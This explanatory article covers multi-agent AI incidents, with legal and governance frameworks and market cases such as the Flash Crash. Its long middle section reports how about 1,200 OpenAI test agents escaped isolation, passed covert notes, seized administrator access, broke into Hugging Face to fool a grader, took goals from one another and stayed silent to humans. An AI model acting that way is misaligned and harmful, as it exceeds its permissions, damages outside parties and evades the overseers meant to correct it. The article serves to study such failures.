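# Multi-agent AI incidents and the legal control of interacting AI agents

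## What is a multi-agent AI incident?

A multi-agent AI incident is an event in which two or more AI agents affect one another, and their interaction contributes materially to harm or to a breach of someone's authority. An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it plan, act with tools, observe the result and repeat. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), organisations sharply increased their use of agents in 2025, and researchers are still working out how to manage the risks of agents in groups. The cases are even more recent, and include the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But much of the analysis draws on older work about how parts that work properly on their own can fail together, and who should pay when they do.

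### Agents and how they meet

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes the two layers of software that turn a model into an agent. A harness converts the model's text into actions, such as a web search, and feeds the result back as new text. A scaffold adds tools, memory and access to services.

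The model then works in a loop. For example, an agent asked to move a dental appointment plans (find the clinic's free slots and compare them with the patient's calendar), acts (opens the clinic's booking page), observes (Thursday is full), and then plans again based on what it found. A chatbot that only answers a question lacks this loop. Chess engines and self-driving cars have one, but they work in a narrow domain, while a language-model agent can attempt almost anything its tools allow. "Plan" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the agent has a mind.

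Two agents form a multi-agent system when the behaviour of one can depend on what the other does. Almost any channel can connect them, such as a message, a structured request from one program to another, or a file that both can open, even if nobody intended the connection. The agents can also share a design, since a company can run many separate instances of one design, each with its own task and its own record of events so far.

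In the simplest arrangement, a lead agent coordinates subagents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of a literature review, where the lead agent splits the question into parts and assigns each to a subagent. Agents from different firms can communicate through a protocol, an agreed format for their messages. Google, for instance, has published one protocol for communication between agents and another for payments. On the open internet, agents interact with others they have no prior connection to. A shopper's personal agent may write to a shop's service agent, and the shop may not know that an AI is writing the shopper's messages.

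Agents can also affect one another just by sharing infrastructure. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. After that, every agent that came across the file treated the list as real. The agents spent four days looking for it, although humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

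Businesses deliberately connect their AI agents less often than talk of "agent economies" might suggest. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, they found many firms with several agents but few that had deliberately connected them. The exceptions were coding tools that start worker agents in parallel, and office assistants that encounter one another in documents and calendars. The group of firms was small, but the finding suggests that unplanned contact between agents deserves at least as much attention as planned teamwork.

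### Three tiers of governance

The options for dealing with a failure depend on who has authority over the agents involved. Reid and colleagues therefore sort multi-agent systems by the minimum common governance that binds any two of the interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report from the same institute, describes a new employee's first days: a personnel agent processes the hire, an IT agent provides access to the company's systems and a finance agent sets up the salary. If the three agents together get the start date wrong, the employer can, without asking anyone else, rewrite their instructions, withdraw their permissions or stop all three.

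Under federated governance, several organisations let their agents interact under agreed rules. For example, a café chain's purchasing agent might order milk from a dairy's sales agent under a standing supply contract. Each company can stop its own agent but can't inspect or stop the other's. They have to handle matters that affect both of them through the contract or through the operator of their trading platform, who might reject incomplete orders or pause trading. Undoing a completed order requires the other company's cooperation or a formal dispute, and both happen at human speed. Parts of this arrangement already exist. The company Pactum supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, though for now the suppliers' negotiators are human.

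In open environments, no common authority controls the agents. For example, when a householder's personal agent asks a plumbing firm's public booking agent for a visit, the householder can switch off only the personal agent, and the firm can restrict or switch off only the booking agent. Reid and colleagues advise firms at this tier to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. Participants can create some order themselves if enough of them adopt the same standards for identity and reputation (political scientists call such an arrangement polycentric), but the infrastructure for it is largely immature.

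A firm can misjudge its own tier. Suppose a shop builds a service agent for human customers and treats it as an in-house system. When a customer sends their own agent, the system includes an agent the shop does not govern, and the shop's tests, which were all designed for human customers, no longer cover what may happen. Nobody has the authority to stop some failures at the edges of the tiers.

### Incident, hazard and a working test

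In everyday speech an incident is anything that goes wrong. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, use the word more narrowly. For them an AI incident requires actual harm, to which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems has led, directly or indirectly. The harm can be:

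- injury to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, which includes financial loss.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, so a near miss counts as a hazard. Perset and Aranda state that both terms cover interactions between AI systems, including agents.

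The OECD's public incident monitor has an entry, *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges*, on research in which interacting agents escalated one another's errors under adversarial testing. The monitor labels it a "hazard" rather than an incident because the article behind the entry reported risks shown in tests and no actual harm. The label is AI-generated and is not an official OECD view.

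"Multi-agent incident" is narrower than the OECD's term because the interaction between agents has to matter, but wider because a breach of authority is enough, even without harm. For example, if two agents together open a confidential product plan that neither had permission to read, and no harm follows, the event is a multi-agent incident but at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

An AI failure is a multi-agent incident if interaction between agents contributed to the harm. This is the case when the harm would not have occurred had each agent acted alone, with the same instructions and tools but without anything the other agents did to it or to its surroundings. The same test applies to a breach of authority.

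Here is an invented case that clearly passes. A bakery chain's ordering agent buys extra flour whenever delivery times lengthen, and the miller's sales agent quotes longer delivery times whenever orders rise. One Friday a lorry breaks down and the miller's agent adds a day to its estimate. The bakery's agent orders more, the miller's agent treats this as a surge in demand and adds two days, and the bakery's agent orders more again. By Monday the chain has bought forty tonnes of flour that it cannot store. The bakery's agent would have placed close to its usual order if the delivery time had stayed steady, and the miller's agent would have left its estimate at one extra day if orders had not risen.

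Nobody would have found this fault by examining either agent alone, because it is sensible to stock up before a delay and to quote a longer wait when orders jump. This is an emergent failure, meaning a failure of the whole system that can't be found by examining each part separately. As Reid and colleagues wrote in their 2025 report, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

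A dental clinic might use one agent for appointments and another for invoices. Suppose the invoicing agent misplaces a decimal point and charges a patient £1,200 instead of £120, and nothing the appointments agent did affected the invoice. This is clearly a single-agent failure, because the patient would have been overcharged even without the appointments agent. The OECD's definition still covers the event as financial harm from an AI system.

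In the borderline case, a letting company's agent misreads a lease and notes in a shared file that a tenant has moved out. A second agent reads the file and has the heating cut off in a flat where a family is living. Read literally, the test makes this a multi-agent incident, because the first agent had no control over the heating and the second would have had no reason to touch it without the first agent's note. But a human clerk who trusted the file would have done the same, and an inspection of the first agent would have revealed the misread lease. The doubt is over the word "materially" in the test. If the second agent could also see meter readings that showed the flat was in use, but relied on the first agent's note anyway, the case for including it is strong. If it had only the file, the event looks more like one agent's mistake with effects beyond what that agent controlled. It is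 not an emergent failure in either case.

Reid and colleagues point out that repeated runs of language models from the same starting state can end differently. An investigator who applies this test to the flour weekend must therefore replay it many times with one agent removed to estimate the probability that the incident would still happen.

Interactions between agents go wrong in different ways, depending on how the agents' goals relate. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarises a classification of these failures by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems. Agents with a common goal may miscoordinate. Agents with partly opposed goals may come into conflict, as when an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Agents that ought to compete may collude, even if no developer intended it.

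There is less evidence from real deployments than these categories suggest. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues conclude that errors can spread and grow as agents pass work along, and that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way at the same time. They add that empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited", and that it is unclear how far older research on multi-agent software applies to agents built on language models. They published the report in February 2026, five months before the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

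### Who stands behind an agent

A single agent may involve up to three parties. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", is the organisation that builds the model or the agent. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to use. If a start-up runs a shopper's personal agent on another company's model, the shopper is the principal, the start-up is the deployer and the model company is a developer. The roles often overlap. The bakery chain is both principal and deployer of its ordering agent, as the miller is of the sales agent, and one AI company may have built the model both agents use.

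The law holds these parties responsible because an agent cannot owe a duty or pay a debt. Under negligence law, a party must pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a party must pay for certain kinds of harm however careful it was. Regulation sets duties in advance, which a public authority can enforce before anyone is harmed.

Negligence is especially hard to apply when agents interact, because reasonable care extends only to harm that a party ought to have foreseen. The bakery chain had no means of inspecting the miller's agent, so it is unclear whether it should have foreseen how that agent would respond to its orders. Gilbert + Tobin list this question as unsettled, along with how to divide a loss among several agents that all contributed. Bengio and colleagues point to an earlier difficulty, which is that with several agents at work it may be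 hard to establish when and how the failure happened. Even a complete record may not settle the matter, because harm can grow out of many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive, which Reid and colleagues call "diffuse causation". In the flour weekend, for example, an investigator could read every message between the two agents and still find no single order or delivery estimate that caused the loss.

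## What happened when 1,200 OpenAI agents found one another?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to write to one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face's computer systems. No human told them to. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents mounting an attack without authorisation.

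The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI runs such tests to find out what a model could do at its most dangerous, so it left out several safeguards that its customers' models have. Each agent had its own virtual computer, with no internet access and no contact with other agents. But all of these computers installed software through one shared service, a package store called Artifactory.

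On the same day as OpenAI's report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates advanced models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include each agent's "chain of thought", the text a model writes while working out what to do. They found that about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

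### Ten weeks of warnings

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. | No recorded response. |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet, partly with the help of such notes. | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. |
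| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of Artifactory. | An alert on 27 June led responders to the message board. On-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic brought Artifactory down. | OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and rebuilt it, which erased the notes. |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board. | OpenAI had restarted the tests the day before. |
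| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. |
| 19 July | Agents took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI was by now shutting the agents down. | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and, on 21 July, told the public. |

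By 27 June, responders had traced suspicious traffic to ExploitGym and had seen agents using Artifactory as a message board. OpenAI alone controlled the agents (singular governance), so it could have stopped them all itself. But the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, says they "should have".

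The rebuild removed the board as a side effect but did not end the behaviour. OpenAI had trained the research model during weeks when agents had a board to use, and the model's agents had a new board within a day of the tests restarting.

OpenAI first heard of the break-in from Hugging Face's announcement, and contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made a similar complaint after OpenAI staff first described the agents' notes in public on 5 August. He called the analysis of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*).

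### A request for help

The agent that started the main board later called itself PHASEONE10841. It had concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag. It had also noticed traces of other agents installing software from the same service. At about 23:00 UTC on 8 July, it posted a short message asking for ideas. (Other agents had started a smaller board some five hours earlier, but PHASEONE10841 had not come across it.)

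Agents that found the message replied to it, and their replies made the board easier for others to find. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many were so compressed that a human reader could understand little of them, yet other agents usually responded sensibly. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents could do this because they were copies of the same or similar models, working on the same or similar tasks. By the end of 13 July, the 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

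OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and most never took part. Those that joined tended to be stuck. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. They did not plan this, since it is often hard to know in advance whether a flaw is usable.

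Impossible tasks may not be the only reason agents went to the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the longer they were allowed to work. An agent with a solvable task could finish and stop, while a stuck agent kept running and had more time to come across the others. The effect of an impossible task is therefore hard to separate from the effect of extra time in these figures.

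Within hours, the group had a way to work out the flag for any task. The agents could have submitted those flags and received full marks, but they read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that the grader would also check how they had found the flag. Nearly everything the group did over the next four days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to fool that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

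The AI Village agents made a similar mistake about their invented contact list. In OpenAI's test, the error was also hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. No agent could submit a flag, see that it had passed and then tell the others.

### The coordinator and the rules

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 found the board. It had a much larger budget, so it could work for much longer. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it took over the work. The investigators call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name.

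PHASEONE[big] divided the problem of fooling the grader into projects and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, many of which passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received an assignment that originated with PHASEONE[big]. But it did not command the group. Its share of all assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, by which time other coordinators had become more active. About half of the group's messages contained information and ideas, about a quarter were questions and requests, and only about 5% explicitly coordinated work.

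The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. One agent could be the "owner" of a file or a job. Agents used HOLD to ask others to wait, STOP to ask them to stop, and VETO to block a proposal. Wijk and colleagues describe a case in which a file that a team relied on disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy but did not restore it immediately, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. The teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed it. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

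At other times the rules did little to restrain the agents. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when none came. Others ignored holds or overwrote one another's work. On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day at least 19 had sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the agent had any right to give orders.

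The group also persuaded agents to try experiments that could crash their own runs or ruin their chances of passing. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to look for volunteers, preferably agents whose budgets had nearly run out. Agents that had already seen a flag were also good candidates. The group called them "poisoned" because it assumed the imaginary examiner would fail them anyway. One recruit with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

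The agents did not always end up agreeing. The agent that first proposed one line of these experiments prepared a more ambitious version, estimated that it might lose its own pass by running it, and called it off minutes before submitting. Another agent tried a risky procedure and never reported back. Within ten minutes, others were warning the whole board not to repeat the procedure.

### Why the group attacked Hugging Face

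PHASEONE10841 had noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked relevant and asked whether anyone had login credentials. On 10 July, another agent found credentials Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return data the agent had no right to see. After a second agent repeated this and posted the result, hundreds of others dropped their projects and joined in. By late afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

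An agent that was on the board when the attack began was very likely to join it. Wijk and colleagues looked at the 533 agents that had been there for at least four hours by that point. Over 90% of them, or about 480, quickly took part, though some only briefly. Over 200 of the roughly 700 attackers must therefore have been newer arrivals. Many of the 500 agents that never took part in the attack had probably stopped running before it began.

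Direct orders explain only some of this. An AI classifier tagged the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives:

- 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it;
- 89 wanted solutions, or records of how other agents had tackled the tasks;
- 25 had an assignment from another agent or were following a division of labour;
- 21 wanted to help other agents or strengthen the group.

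Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because the attack seemed to serve an aim they already had. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the agents mainly as looking for solutions to copy, but Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the grader worked, since the agents already had a way to produce the flags.

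Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Others objected only to particular actions. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset from a system the group had broken into, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent obeyed. Neither seems to have objected to the break-in itself.

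The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about any of this. They found between three and six, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others that they had no way to reach anyone. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, the eleven agents that the investigators' AI tools ranked as the attack's main coordinators were no longer running. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so this cannot have been a deliberate response to it. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out.

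### What the group could do that one agent could not

Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The clearest examples are the experiments that ended an agent's run. An agent learns nothing more after it submits its answer, so information about the grading was useful only if it could reach agents that were still working. One volunteer, with technical help from about half a dozen others, sent back part of the command that started the grader. Work could also continue beyond a single run, as when PHASEONE10841 handed over its notes. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

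But Wijk and colleagues doubt that coordination helped as much as the volume of messages suggests. In the period studied, the agents never achieved their main goal of finding a general way to get past the grader. The investigators could not tell how hard the milestones were without further experiments, or how much of the coordination distracted agents from their goals. Some large projects may have had no sound basis. For example, PHASEONE[big] hoped that Hugging Face might host part of the test, and the investigators could not find out whether it had good reason to. Agents also made confident but wrong predictions about when their computers would next reset, and one agent persuaded others to rush their plans because of them.

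The attack still meets the definition of a multi-agent incident because, in July, agents relied on what others had posted. One GPT-5.6 agent took a credential from the board and used it to read protected data. Without the board, it would have had to find its own way to get access. A single agent could also do some harm. On 13 May, during training, one used a publicly exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a file, and there is no sign that others helped it.

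The incident was only partly an emergent failure, because some of the causes were visible in single agents. When OpenAI went back through its training records, it found individual agents cheating on tasks and probing systems they were not supposed to touch. But nobody could have seen from one agent how quickly a discovery would turn hundreds of others towards the same target. The best check would be to rerun the tests many times without the message board, but outsiders cannot do this because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident.

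### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI identifies four patterns of misalignment, its term for behaviour that departs from what the developer intended:

- Reward hacking: agents looked for ways to score well without doing the task as intended. In one training run that contributed to the research model, complex cheating of this kind became more common and sometimes earned a reward, which reinforced it.
- Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks: agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.
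- Unauthorised communication: OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that they carried the habit over to situations where they did not have the tool. Over the same training run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly flat, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.
- Adopting goals from one another: agents did not reliably distrust instructions from other agents. One paused because its next step would do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued.

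Testing one agent at a time could reveal reward hacking and persistence, but it would be much less likely to reveal how an agent responds when hundreds of others are urging it on.

In the technical report, OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario", a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew them away from their goals. It also stresses the models lacked the safeguards its customers get. In later experiments, OpenAI's production software and instructions could reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

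These results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests after the incident, and the company had improved its monitors with that incident in mind. The results also show how much depended on safeguards that were switched off. Developers will always need to test models with some protections removed, so the fact that protections were missing here does not make a repeat unlikely.

The incident was more of an outlier in scale than in behaviour. Agents had been leaving notes for one another since May in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes a separate case, made public in September, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. It also reports that an agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute invented human identities to win approval for malicious code. The METR and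 Redwood investigation did not cover whether the July behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

### What the investigations could not establish

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. They were not paid, but they used free access to OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dates from 7 July or later. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they mark. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting decisions.

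The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and that less important channels carried a small minority of the messages. But at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain actions that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and they cannot rule out subtler ones.

Most transcripts were also too long for people to read, so the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the behaviour look more innocent, and the coordination more impressive, than they were. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's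 HuggingFace investigation*, one researcher jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The explanations of why agents acted as they did depend more on the analysing agents' judgment than the counts of agents and messages do.

OpenAI's report covers a longer period, but the company is investigating itself. It hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims. Forlini notes that the report leaves out the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues do not print the instructions either, but write that they made clear an agent should use only the intended flaw. OpenAI says it is still reviewing why its staff did not react sooner, so the decision on 27 June remains largely unexplained.

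### Were the agents "rogue"?

Much of the press called the agents "rogue". In Techdirt, Glyn Moody objects that the word is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures more important issues. The agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them, not turning against the company for reasons of their own. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the case a "textbook-perfect" example of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* likewise describes an objective pursued far beyond what researchers intended.

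The word partly fits. No human ordered the attack, many agents recognised that it was out of bounds, and some had stopped working on their own tasks. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". But the word can also mislead, because even these agents were mostly helping others to pass the same test. The group's own vocabulary can mislead too. An agent that accepted "sacrifice" gave up its remaining budget and its chance of a good score, while the same model went on running in hundreds of other agents.

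The incident depended partly on decisions by people at OpenAI, who gave agents tasks that could not be solved, connected all the agents to one service, ran the tests without the monitors used elsewhere, and let a run continue after an alert had led staff to the message board. Calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from those decisions because it suggests that the cause lay in the agents.

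## How can harm arise when every automated system follows its own rules?

Automated systems can do harm together even when each does exactly what its owner set it up to do, unlike OpenAI's agents, which broke rules on their way into Hugging Face. The best-measured cases come from markets, because exchanges and online shops publish prices to the cent, and traders and retailers used pricing programs long before anyone built agents on language models. Many of those programs were much simpler than an AI agent, which makes it easier to see where the harm came from.

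### The textbook that cost $23 million

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in a Berkeley biology laboratory went on Amazon to buy a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Michael Eisen, the head of the laboratory, describes how he kept reloading the page until he understood the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

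Both rules make some commercial sense. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book. It had far more customer ratings than most sellers, so some buyers might pay extra to buy from it, and it could then buy profnath's copy and keep the difference.

Neither rule runs away by itself. Against a rival that stayed at $40, profnath would charge $39.93 and bordeebook $50.82, and both prices would stay there. But when the two programs responded to each other, every full round multiplied both prices by the same factor:

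0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

If its price rises 27% a round, a $100 book passes $20 million in the 52nd round. The $100 is an assumption, since nobody recorded the starting price, but the rate of increase fits the prices Eisen saw. When his laboratory first looked, bordeebook's copy must have been priced at about $2.2 million, and ten rounds raise that to $23.7 million, its peak price on 18 April. By the next day somebody had noticed, and profnath's price was down to $106.23. Bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

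In this feedback loop, each system's output becomes the other's input. If one seller charges *a* times the other's price, and the other charges *b* times the first's, each round multiplies both prices by *a* × *b*. Prices grow without limit if this product is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. With more sellers in a ring, the same rule applies to the product of all their multipliers. Against profnath's multiplier of 0.9983, any markup above about 0.17% would have started an upward spiral, though a small markup would have made it much slower. Two sellers who both used 0.9983 would have halved their prices in about 204 rounds.

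A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the price spiral, and Eisen points out that neither had one. An inspector examining each program separately could have found that weakness, but not the spiral, because it depended on a number in the other seller's program. The invented bakery and miller had the same problem, with order sizes and delivery times in place of prices.

### The Flash Crash

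In a cascade, each system handles its share of a problem by passing some of it on, so the problem spreads. The standard example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by about 1,000 points in under five minutes and regained nearly all of it in the next fifteen, with no news to explain either move. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's account at length. The two sources are not fully independent, because the regulators had drawn on an early version of the paper.

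At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already volatile and offers to buy were declining, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The press widely named Waddell & Reed as the seller, according to CNNMoney (2010), and the firm said it had not meant to disrupt the market. The seller used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the contracts sold.

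This rule is sensible in a normal market, where high volume usually means plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders quickly resell the same contracts to one another. During the crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times its earlier level, so the program's 9% share meant larger sales. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very fast and avoid holding much for long. Others bought E-minis while selling the matching shares or funds, which carried the selling from the futures market into the stock market. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate in the final version of their paper that the high-frequency traders and other short-term middlemen never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts. They could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000, and near their limit they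 would buy more only at a much lower price. By 2:45:28, the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Individual shares kept falling for longer. Many small investors had left standing instructions to sell if a price dropped to a certain level, and the resulting sales pushed prices down further. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 in about four minutes.

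Researchers and officials have argued ever since about what caused the crash, including the role of Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who was breaking the rules that day by placing large orders he intended to cancel. If he caused the crash, it is a poor example of harm from systems that follow their rules. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders and creating artificial prices that day. At times his orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell.

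Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a second paper titled *The Flash Crash*, studied every E-mini order, including those that never led to a trade. They found that orders placed as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices, and concluded that he was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. They thought uneasy market conditions and the way the fund sold its contracts were enough to explain it. Their finding conflicts with Sarao's admission that his orders distorted prices. But even the CFTC describes the imbalance as only one of several things that contributed to the crash, so Sarao may have made a fragile market more fragile without being the main cause.

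High-frequency traders got much of the public blame. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could react. In the final version, they add that these traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices collapsed. The traders' programs were behaving as usual, but that behaviour did more harm because the market had changed.

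A third paper, *The Flash Crash* by Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), points to the links between markets. Normally, if a contract becomes cheap in one market, traders buy it there and sell its equivalent elsewhere, so a large seller can indirectly reach buyers in many markets. Menkveld and Yueshen present what they call suggestive evidence that this trading broke down and left the fund with only the buyers in its own market. A summary in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, adds that the stocks whose prices first diverged across markets were also the first to crash.

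None of these explanations is easy to test because, as Aldrich and colleagues point out, nobody can rerun that afternoon and analysts do not have the programs that were trading. But every explanation except the charge against Sarao describes ordinary trading programs that became dangerous in combination.

### High prices without an agreement

Nobody wanted a $23 million textbook or a one-cent share, but sometimes the programs' owners benefit from the interaction at their customers' expense. In tacit coordination, competitors keep prices high without agreeing to, because each responds to the others in a way that makes undercutting unprofitable.

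Suppose two kiosks each earn £10 a day while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns £15 on the first day. Its rival then retaliates, and the kiosk that cut its price earns £6, £7 and £8 over the next three days as prices climb back. Undercutting therefore earns it £36 over the four days, compared with £40 if it had left its price alone.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs could arrive at such behaviour by trial and error. In their main experiments, two simulated firms set prices at the same time, over and over, each choosing from 15 possible prices. Each firm's program could see only the two prices from the round before. It kept a table with an estimated long-run value for every price in every situation, 3,375 entries in all, and after each round it updated one entry:

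new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best value available next)

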